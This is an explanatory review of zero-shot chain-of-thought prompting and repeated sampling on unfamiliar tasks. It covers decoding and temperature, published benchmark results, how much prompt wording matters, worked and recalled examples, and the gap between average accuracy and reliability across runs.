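# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting and diverse reasoning paths on unfamiliar tasks

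## What the terms mean and what makes a task unfamiliar

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. In the zero-shot form, the user asks for the steps without supplying a solved example. A related technique runs the model several times on the same question and compares the different lines of reasoning, for instance by returning the most frequent answer (self-consistency). Both techniques date from 2022, when most models answered immediately unless prompted otherwise. Many current models write out steps without being asked.

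Much of the interest in both techniques concerns tasks unlike those in a model's training. Results on these tasks are hard to interpret, partly because "unfamiliar" and "reliable" can each mean several different things.

### From probabilities to text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give in its usual left-to-right form:

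P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just written, so written steps can affect the answer.

The probabilities do not settle which token comes next. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. (That is not the same as finding the likeliest complete text, which would mean comparing an unmanageable number of continuations.) Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is by dividing every logit u before the softmax:

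p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5, the top token's probability rises to 87% and the last token's falls below 2%. At T = 2, the probabilities are roughly 51%, 31% and 19%. The ranking never changes. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes only how widely the decoding explores, not the model's knowledge. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so "temperature 0" means greedy decoding, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes as the limit as T approaches zero.

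Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that always favouring probable text had this effect on the 2019 model GPT-2, and that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. Sampling from the full distribution instead produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens add up to a substantial chance of picking a bad one. The usual remedy is to sample only from the k most likely tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p (top-p). *DoubtLess* (2026) reports that the recommended settings for reasoning with Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, are a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95.

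The looping problem persists in models that write long chains of reasoning. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 0.617 with greedy decoding and 0.733 at temperature 0.6 on the same problems, because greedy runs tended to loop or hit the length limit. An experiment that compares one greedy answer with a vote over many sampled answers changes both the decoding method and the number of answers, so some of the gain may come from the switch to sampling rather than from the vote.

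Temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text twice, either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers sent a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers traced the differences to rounding. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. After the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

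### One problem, four prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with a word problem. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have? In the paper's illustration, the model answered 27 when it responded immediately. When it wrote out the steps, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

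Direct answering means giving an answer with no written reasoning. Wei and colleagues define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final output. They chose the term over "explanation" because explanations typically come after an answer. They also cautioned that the steps only suggest how a model might have reached its answer, since nobody can yet fully describe the model's underlying computation.

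Prompts also differ in how many solved examples they contain. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms for this. A zero-shot prompt states the task in words and gives no examples. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the question, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. The model's weights stay fixed in both cases, so "shots" refers only to examples in the prompt. A solved example with its reasoning written out is a worked example.

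Putting the two distinctions together gives four ways to pose the apples question:

| Prompt | What accompanies the question | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answering | Nothing | A number |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | An instruction to reason step by step | Steps, then a number |
| Few-shot, direct answering | Similar problems with bare answers: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3; the answer is 11 | A number |
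| Few-shot with worked examples | The same problems with steps: 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11 | Steps, then a number |

Wei and colleagues studied few-shot prompts with worked examples. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced the zero-shot version in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Brown and colleagues pointed out that a zero-shot prompt can be "unfairly hard" even for people, because a request without examples may leave the expected format unclear. Adding examples may therefore help partly by showing the model what an answer should look like.

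A reasoning path is one sampled chain of thought together with its answer. The apples question has several correct paths. A model might work out that the cafeteria lost 20 apples and gained 6, a net loss of 14, and then subtract 14 from 23. It might also stop too early, after subtracting 20 from 23, and answer 3.

### Models that reason by default

A reasoning model learns during training to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how its developers took a base model and applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They gave one reward for a correct answer and another for enclosing the reasoning between markers before the answer. They supplied no worked solutions to imitate. During training,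 the model began to reflect on its reasoning and try alternative approaches.

Users often cannot switch off reasoning in current models. According to OpenAI's developer documentation as of November 2026, a hidden chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests for no reasoning. *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 among the models that always reason, and says that Mistral's models reason only on request. It also says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept a temperature setting.

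These restrictions limit what outside researchers can test. They cannot measure direct answering on a model that always reasons, so they cannot repeat the clean 2022 comparison of answers with and without reasoning steps. Where the temperature is fixed, they can still run the model many times but cannot use that setting to change how much the runs vary. Requesting more reasoning also does not always produce it. UK AISI notes that the requested effort is a ceiling for GPT-5.6 models, which may write no reasoning on a prompt they rate as easy.

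### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

**New instances of a known task.** If the cafeteria starts with 41 eggs instead of 23 apples, uses 17 and buys 12 more, the same two steps give the answer, 36. This is the mildest form of novelty, though larger instances are harder. In *OMEGA*, a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) train models to count the rectangles inside an octagon and test them on a twelve-sided figure. The same strategy still works, but there is more to count and there are more chances to make a mistake.

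A task can be unfamiliar because it combines known steps in a new way, so that the model has practised every step but never the sequence. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) give the example of a model trained to translate English to French and French to German, then tested on English to German. Sun and colleagues pair problems about the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers with problems about the roots of a polynomial, then ask for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. This is harder than the translation example because the model has to merge the two skills, not just apply one after the other.

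A task can be unfamiliar because its usual rules have changed. Suppose the numbers in the apples problem are in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The procedure is still to subtract 20 and add 6, but the correct answer is now written 10. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic will write 9, a digit that base 9 does not have. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 tasks of this type, called counterfactual variants. They include a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. A wrong answer might only mean that the model ignored or misread the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easy control question for each task. In base 9, they ask which number follows a given number; after 8, the answer should be 10. A model that passes the control but fails the addition understands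 the new rule but cannot apply it to the problem.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. For a model trained only on replacement, moving letters twice to reach PLEAP requires an operation it has never seen. If its training had included replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing, the same question would only be a new combination of familiar operations.

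These kinds are not sharply separated. Sun and colleagues include problems in which every operation is familiar but the usual strategy fails. In training, a model counts the five-letter words it can form from a small stock of letters by going through the cases. In testing, it must count words of length n from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Listing cases does not work for general n, but the model can count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the 3 that use a single letter throughout. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) raises a different difficulty, which is that a model may know from general reading what an "advisor" is, yet never have trained on a question that requires following the relation from a student to an advisor. Whether that counts as unseen depends on which stage of training one has in mind. Zhao and colleagues also vary the length of problems and the format of questions,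 and either can make a task unfamiliar even when its operations are not.

The distinctions matter in practice. In experiments on data structures, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that the benefits of training on multi-step tasks persisted when the shape of the trees and graphs changed. Performance improved only modestly on tasks that needed new skills, such as calculating in several dimensions.

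### Why newness is hard to prove

To show that a task is new to a model, someone has to search the training data and fail to find it. Brown and colleagues, who had GPT-3's training data, searched it for overlap with their test questions. They concluded that the overlap had little effect on most results, though they flagged or withheld scores on a few datasets. Outsiders cannot run this search if a developer does not disclose its training data. A search for matching wording would also miss paraphrases, translations, and other problems of the same design.

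Wu and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as training sets grow and larger models memorise more of them. They claim only that the ordinary version of each task is far more frequent in the training data than the changed version, not that the changed version is absent. Base 9 may well appear in the data, and they included bases 8 and 16 precisely because those are more common than 9 and 11. A drop in performance from the ordinary to the changed version is informative even if the model was trained on both.

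Zhao and colleagues take the stricter approach of training models from scratch on data they generated themselves, so they know exactly what each model has seen. But most of these models are tiny by current standards, and they are trained only on letter strings, so their failures do not show that a model trained on much of the internet would also fail. Researchers tend to be surest that a task is new to a model when the model is least like the ones people use. Brown and colleagues left open the related question of whether a model that succeeds at a task has learned it from the prompt or recognised something from training.

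### Accuracy, reliability and knowing when an answer is wrong

Average accuracy is the share of a set of questions that a model gets right. Reliability, as used here, is how dependably it gives the right answer to the same question across repeated runs. Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. For example, one model might always solve the same 70 of 100 questions and always fail the other 30, while a second has a 70% chance of solving each question on every run. Both average 70%. But if a user asks the second model one question five times, the chance of five correct answers is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, while the first model gets either all five right or none.

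Many published scores measure average accuracy but not reliability. Wei and colleagues, for example, relied on greedy decoding and mostly scored one answer per question. Comparing raw texts would not measure reliability either, because different wording doesn't always mean a different answer. Some of the Feynman texts have "Queens, New York" and others have "New York City", and both are true.

A signal of error is something a user can observe without knowing the right answer, and that tends to look different when the model is wrong. Disagreement between runs is an obvious candidate. It would work for the second imaginary model, which usually gives some right answers along with its wrong ones, but it could fail entirely for the first, which may give the same wrong answer every time. This can happen on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that defaults to base-10 arithmetic will answer the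 base-9 apples question with 9 on every run.

### Three recurring benchmarks

Three sets of test questions recur in this research. Each is a fixed collection, so at best it contains new instances of known tasks.

- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, much like the apples question.
- MATH contains problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions; researchers often use a selection of 500, known as MATH-500.
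- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists.

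## How an instruction to reason step by step works without examples

The original form of zero-shot chain-of-thought uses two prompts, one to get the reasoning and another to get the answer. Kojima and colleagues illustrate it with a word problem about Halloween sweets. Megan gets 11 pieces from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and the problem is to find how many days they will last if she eats 8 a day. When prompted for the answer directly, the model output 3 instead of the correct answer, 2.

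### Two prompts for one question

The first prompt contains the question followed by the opening words of an answer, "Let's think step by step." A language model continues whatever text it receives, and an answer that opens this way is more likely to go on with steps than with a bare number. Here the model added 11 and 5 to get 16, then divided the 16 pieces into two days of 8. (With today's chat models, the instruction normally goes in the user's request instead.)

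The second prompt consists of the whole first prompt, the model's reasoning, and the phrase "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed it with 2. Kojima and colleagues adapted the final phrase to the type of question, using "among A through E" for multiple-choice questions. A short program then extracted the first number or letter in the completion, so if the model wrote "probably 375 and 376", the program recorded 375. Few-shot prompts do not need this second stage because their examples already show how an answer should end.

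The second prompt includes the model's reasoning as ordinary text, whether or not it is right. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. The model correctly calculated that the ride cost 9 × 9 = 81 dollars, but then took an unnecessary step, subtracting 81 from 117, the price of all 13 tickets, and answered 36. The instruction to reason step by step doesn't indicate where to stop. Kojima and colleagues sorted 50 wrong answers produced without examples by hand and found one unnecessary step in 10% of them, compared with 2.4% of the wrong answers that followed worked examples.

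### The results of 2022

Most of the experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% with direct answering to 78.7% with the instruction. On GSM8K it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight examples that showed answers without reasoning reached 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K, while prompts with eight examples that included the reasoning did best, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

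The gains depended on the task. Accuracy changed only slightly on two sets of easier arithmetic problems, which need little multi-step calculation. It rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on the other. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model chose the expected answer, "child's room", when it answered directly. With the instruction, it reasoned that a child's room is usually in a house, and chose "house". In other cases, the model named two or three options when the test allowed only one.

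Some of the apparent gains came from the second prompt and not from the reasoning. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it. The instruction raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%, but guessing on a yes-or-no question should score about 50%, so without the instruction the model probably often failed to write a usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues changed the final phrase to "The answer is", direct answering scored 53.8% and answering with the instruction scored 87.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge, the same change removed the gain. The main results, on MultiArith and GSM8K, hardly changed.

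The instruction also did almost nothing for small models. The original GPT-3 came in four sizes, and the three smaller ones stayed at around 2% on MultiArith with the instruction. The largest, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), went from 3.3% to 19.0%. Similarly, on GSM8K, the version of Google's PaLM with 8 billion parameters went from 2.1% to 2.4%, while the version with 540 billion went from 12.5% to 43.0%. The small models probably failed because they didn't produce any actual reasoning. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, responded to a problem about cupcakes by writing "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on up to 25, leaving every step blank.

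### How much the wording matters

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different openings on MultiArith. These are some of them:

| Opening words of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| None (direct answering) | 17.7% |
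| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

The word "First" did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", presumably because it also leads the model to write a sequence of steps. All nine openings that encouraged reasoning beat direct answering, though the best scored 33 percentage points higher than the worst. The misleading and irrelevant openings scored between 9.3% and 18.8%, ranging from well below direct answering to about the same, so adding just any text before the answer is evidently not enough.

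Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, found that extending the standard phrase to "Let's think step by step, you must think more steps" could improve the accuracy of older OpenAI models. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 76.1% on GSM8K and from 58.3% to 72.6% on StrategyQA, but did not change on three of the eight test sets.

Comparing wordings requires questions with known answers. Someone with a new kind of task and no answer key can't test which wording suits it, and has to use one that did well on other tasks. The published figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers compared the wordings on the same questions they used for the reported results.

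### Worked examples from the wrong task

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that worked examples outperformed the instruction, but only when they matched the task. They also placed worked examples from CommonsenseQA before mathematics problems from MultiArith and AQuA. MultiArith problems require a number as the answer, while AQuA's algebra problems use the same multiple-choice format as CommonsenseQA.

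| Prompt | MultiArith (number) | AQuA (letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| Worked examples from CommonsenseQA | 27.0% | 31.9% |
| Instruction alone | 78.7% | 33.5% |
| Worked examples from a matching task | 88.2% | 39.0% |

The borrowed examples each state what sort of thing the answer must be, say which option fits, and end with a letter. In a sample from the MultiArith test, Paige and her friends earn one point for every 4 pounds of paper they recycle, and they recycle 14 pounds and 2 pounds, which makes 16 pounds and 4 points. The model wrote a single sentence saying they had earned 3 points, with no calculation. It had copied the brevity of the examples, which is enough for a question such as where people keep grapes but too little for arithmetic. On AQuA, which shares the examples' multiple-choice format, the same examples worked nearly as well as the instruction.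 Kojima and colleagues concluded that models use examples mostly to infer the format of the answer and much less to learn the task.

Of the 2022 results, this one is the most relevant to unfamiliar tasks. A new task may have no matched examples, and without them the 88.2% isn't achievable. The remaining options are examples from another task, which scored 27.0% on MultiArith, and the instruction alone, which scored 78.7%. The instruction is safer because it contains no task-specific content that could be wrong for the new task.

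A person who understands the new task can write examples for it, just as anyone who knows base 9 can work through a sum in base 9. This isn't possible when nobody involved knows how to solve the problem, or when a service has to answer whatever its users send. A subtler risk is that someone supplies examples that look suitable but aren't.

The experiment was limited to one model, one source of borrowed examples and a single run for each condition. The examples were also very different from the questions, and examples from a more similar task might have helped. This difference does not show that MultiArith was unfamiliar to the model, whose training data may have included similar questions.

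### What examples do for stronger models

Newer models need examples less, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples on GSM8K and MATH, using open-weight models including the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 families. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so the prompts differed only in the examples.

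Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in the scoring. Widely used testing software took the last number in a model's text as its answer to a GSM8K question, even when the model had put its answer in a box. A model that boxed 9 apples and then mentioned the original 23 would get no credit. Worked examples partly hid the fault, because they taught models to finish with the answer. Without examples, models lost marks for correct work. Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the box, at first only for the zero-shot scores, which rose above all the others. That comparison was uneven, but they later applied the new scoring to every condition.

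With the corrected scoring, eight worked examples mostly did no better than none, and often did worse. How Cheng and colleagues chose the examples made little difference. Even solutions written by stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, produced little or no gain over the instruction alone.

Two further tests explain why. In one, which still used the old scoring, the researchers blanked out parts of the examples. Some of the benefit remained when they left only the phrase "So the answer is", but it disappeared when they blanked that out too. In the other, they shuffled the words in the examples or replaced half of the words with "XXX". Accuracy hardly fell in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were learning a method from the examples.

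Examples still clearly helped weaker models, including LLaMA3.2-1B, the smallest of its family, and two older models from 2023, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. Size was not the deciding factor, since Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is much smaller than Qwen-7B, did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models saw so many written-out solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

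Two prompts can produce the same average accuracy but different answers. LLaMA3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with and without examples. It missed 91 questions both ways, 92 only without examples, and 91 only with them. About half of the mistakes it made with one prompt disappeared with the other, which is useful when several reasoning paths are compared.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, and from two kinds of problem that are very common in training data. If their explanation is right, the results may not extend to unfamiliar tasks, where a model has no store of similar solutions to draw on. A strong model might then benefit from a good example, as a weak one does.

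There is a little evidence from outside mathematics. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) tests models on data structures, which are the arrangements that programs use to store information. It includes a comparison of prompts on three of them:

| Prompt | Heap | Suffix tree | Red-black tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Three solved examples | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
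| Plan first, then solve | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The plain instruction worked much better than three solved examples on the two harder structures. These are standard textbook topics, so the result extends the evidence to more subjects but doesn't show how well the instruction works when the rules are new.

### Asking for a plan first

The table also includes a more elaborate kind of zero-shot prompt. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) started from the mistakes that models make after "Let's think step by step". The model got 46 of their 100 sample GSM8K problems wrong. They attributed 27 of the errors to misunderstanding the problem, 12 to a missing step and 7 to faulty calculation.

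To reduce missing steps, Wang and colleagues asked the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to extract the relevant variables and their values, work out intermediate results and pay attention to the calculation. On six sets of arithmetic problems, text-davinci-003 averaged 70.4% with the original phrase, 72.9% with the planning prompt and 76.7% with PS+, which came within one point of the 77.6% reached with hand-written worked examples. When the researchers combined the prompts with voting over ten answers, PS+ still scored three points higher than the original phrase on GSM8K.

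The errors changed roughly as intended. With PS+, missing-step errors fell from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5, but misunderstandings stayed at 27. This is a serious limitation for unfamiliar tasks, where misreading an unusual rule is one of the main dangers, because a careful plan based on a misreading still gives the wrong answer.

The gains may also be smaller than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried several wordings on each test set, and their main results for AQuA and GSM8K use the one that scored highest. On AQuA, four versions of the planning prompt ranged from 42.5% to 46.0%, a difference of about nine questions out of 254. Extra detail could also lower accuracy. A prompt that asked the model to extract the variables first, without making a plan, scored 50.5% on GSM8K, compared with 56.4% for the original phrase.

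The advantage did not carry over to the 2025 tests on data structures, where planning scored lower than the plain instruction on all three tasks. On red-black trees, planning scored 0.20 and the plain instruction scored 0.91. The original ranking therefore depends on the task and the model, but one benchmark is not enough to conclude that planning prompts have stopped working in general.

### Having the model recall similar problems

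Another approach has the model write its own worked examples. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this analogical prompting in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*. The prompt instructs the model to recall three to five relevant and distinct problems, solve each one, and then solve the original problem, all in a single response.

In one case, an airline sets aside three steak meals and three fish meals for a crew of six, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 recalled problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag without putting them back and applied the same method to the meals, giving 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5. Nobody had to find a matching example, which helps when none exists.

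The gains from recalled problems over the plain instruction varied considerably. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.8% on GSM8K, from 33.9% to 37.3% on MATH, and from 44.8% to 57.6% on a task about the order of events in time. Yasunaga and colleagues also tested programming problems published in 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. GPT-3.5 solved 9% of these at the first attempt with the plain instruction, 13% with recalled problems, and 15% when it also wrote a short tutorial on the concepts involved. GPT-4 solved 16%, 17% and 19% respectively.

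The method relies on the model having relevant knowledge. The weakest model tested scored 2% with every zero-shot prompt, including this one. In a review of 50 failures on mathematics problems, the recalled problems were irrelevant in 10 cases and had wrong solutions in 12. In another 12, the recalled problems were sound but the new problem went beyond them, typically because it was harder. In 8 more, the model followed its examples too closely. The last two kinds of failure seem especially likely on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model asked to add in base 9 might recall several base-10 sums and apply the base-10 rules.

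The analogies may not have caused the gains. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) prompted models to recall unrelated problems instead. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 71.5% after recalling relevant problems and 75.3% after recalling biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. Unrelated problems also did better on MATH, and on GSM8K with two Llama models. Relevant problems had the highest average score only on a group of five logic, sorting and time-order tasks, with 63.2% compared with 61.9% for the closest alternative.

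Qin and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the recalled solutions. For a question about adding numbers in base 7, the relevant example was a hard puzzle about finding an unknown base, while an unrelated example was the equation 2x + 5 = 10. They checked samples by hand and found correct solutions for 62% of the relevant examples, compared with 86% of randomly chosen mathematics problems.

Qin and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of the examples matters and their relevance does not, but one of their experiments suggests that both do. When they replaced the answers in the examples with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, the model's accuracy on MATH rose to 44.4% with relevant examples and to only 40.0% with random mathematics problems. On GSM8K the two were about equal. Relevant examples may well be better when their solutions are right, which is hardest to ensure on a task the model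 has not mastered. The researchers did not rerun the plain instruction "Let's think step by step", so their results do not show whether recalling problems still beats it in the later models.

The biology result seems to conflict with the 2022 test, in which borrowed examples did harm. The instructions probably explain the difference. Qin and colleagues' prompt still told the model to explain its solution and box the answer, whereas in the 2022 test only the examples showed the model what to write. GPT-3.5 was also newer than text-davinci-002 and may have been less likely to copy the form of the preceding text.

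The usual advice for reasoning models is to leave these additions out. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) reports guidance that such models work best with straightforward prompts and that telling them to reason step by step may hinder them. According to the same guidance, examples can still help when the output has complex requirements. That fits Cheng and colleagues' finding about format, although it is practical advice, not the result of a controlled test.

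## Which tasks and models gain from the instruction

The large gains that Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022 combined the effect of the instruction with the effect of the written reasoning, because models at the time seldom reasoned without being told to. When a model writes out steps unprompted, the instruction may add nothing, even though the reasoning helps a good deal.

### Two different comparisons

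A researcher can measure the effect of the instruction by comparing the model's normal responses to prompts with and without it. Measuring the effect of reasoning requires stopping the model from reasoning in one of the two conditions.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, made both comparisons on the same 1,037 questions from ten past LSATs, the admission test for American law schools. Eight reasoning models answered the questions under three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert instructor with a method for analysing each option, and an instruction to give a single letter and nothing else. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

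Ku then switched off reasoning in the two models that allowed it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. The wording of the prompt had made no difference, but reasoning removed more than half of the errors each model made without it. The gain was largest on logical reasoning questions, at nearly 4 points for both models. On reading comprehension, it was 2.7 points for GPT-5 and only 0.2 for Claude Opus 4. The models may have seen these older questions in training, but a test from April 2025, later than their training data, showed larger gaps of 5.2 and 7.8 points. That test had only 77 questions, so those figures are imprecise.

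When an instruction helps, it seems to do so by getting the model to reason at all. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared several prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions. Five of them led the model to reason, including the plain instruction, a planning prompt and a prompt to write its own examples. Each scored 3.9 to 4.7 points higher than direct answering, and none was clearly better than the others. Two techniques that did not ask for reasoning, one of which repeated the prompt, brought no improvement.

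### Gains by type of task

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. In the remaining categories, from commonsense questions to translation, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

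Papers about prompting tend to feature tasks on which prompting works, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, while questions about commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. Adding worked examples hardly changed which tasks benefited. A task with several steps did not necessarily benefit either, since the models did no better with written reasoning on MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together.

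Chain-of-thought prompting improved the overall score on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Sprague and colleagues found that as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On the others, direct answering was almost as accurate. The equals sign is a crude marker of calculation, and a user can't always check for it beforehand because it may appear only in the response. For questions outside mathematics, the researchers found no feature that predicted when reasoning would help.

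They explain the pattern by dividing a problem into planning and execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Planning turns the words into an equation, 1.2 × n = 48. Execution solves it, giving n = 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan in a formal language, such as a Python program, and then compared three ways of executing it:

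- The model gave the answer immediately after writing the plan.
- The model worked through its plan step by step.
- Ordinary software ran the plan, using a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automatic theorem prover for logic.

Writing a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the gain from chain-of-thought. Most of the gain came from working through the steps, especially in mathematics. The software did better still in most cases. Written reasoning therefore appears to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which conventional programs do more accurately. Sprague and colleagues call chain-of-thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such programs.

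This suggests checking whether an unfamiliar task requires intermediate results, not just whether it looks difficult. Adding long numbers in base 9 requires them, because each column may produce a carry. Software could do the addition, but it can't correct a plan that uses the wrong base. The evidence for unfamiliar tasks is indirect, since most of the 20 datasets were well known and the models may have trained on some of the questions.

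### Average accuracy and reliability

Those results are averages over many questions, usually with one model answer per question. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked five non-reasoning models and three reasoning models each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 25 times under every prompt. They told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, in one prompt, told it to think step by step in another, and specified neither approach in a third.

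The instruction generally raised the average accuracy of non-reasoning models compared with the direct prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

The results looked different when Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right in all 25 runs. With the instruction, the share of such questions rose by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of those three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the largest gain in average accuracy.

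For example, suppose a model answers ten questions many times. When it answers directly, it always gets the six easy ones right and the four hard ones wrong, for an average of 60%. With the instruction, it has a 96% chance of getting each easy question right on any run and a 40% chance on each hard one, so its average rises to 73.6%. But the chance of getting an easy question right 25 times in a row is 0.96²⁵, or about 36%, so it will probably get only about two of the six right on all 25 runs. The average rises because the hard questions gain far more than the easy ones lose, but the model will almost never get a hard question right on all 25 runs.

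Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the use. Someone who asks each question once benefits from the higher average, but a company that runs the same check thousands of times may prefer a model that never fails on the easy cases. The standard of 25 correct answers out of 25 is also strict. In the example, most of the easy questions would still meet a standard of 90% correct. Answers probably vary more in part because the model randomly chooses many more tokens in a chain of thought than in a one-letter answer, so runs can diverge at more points.

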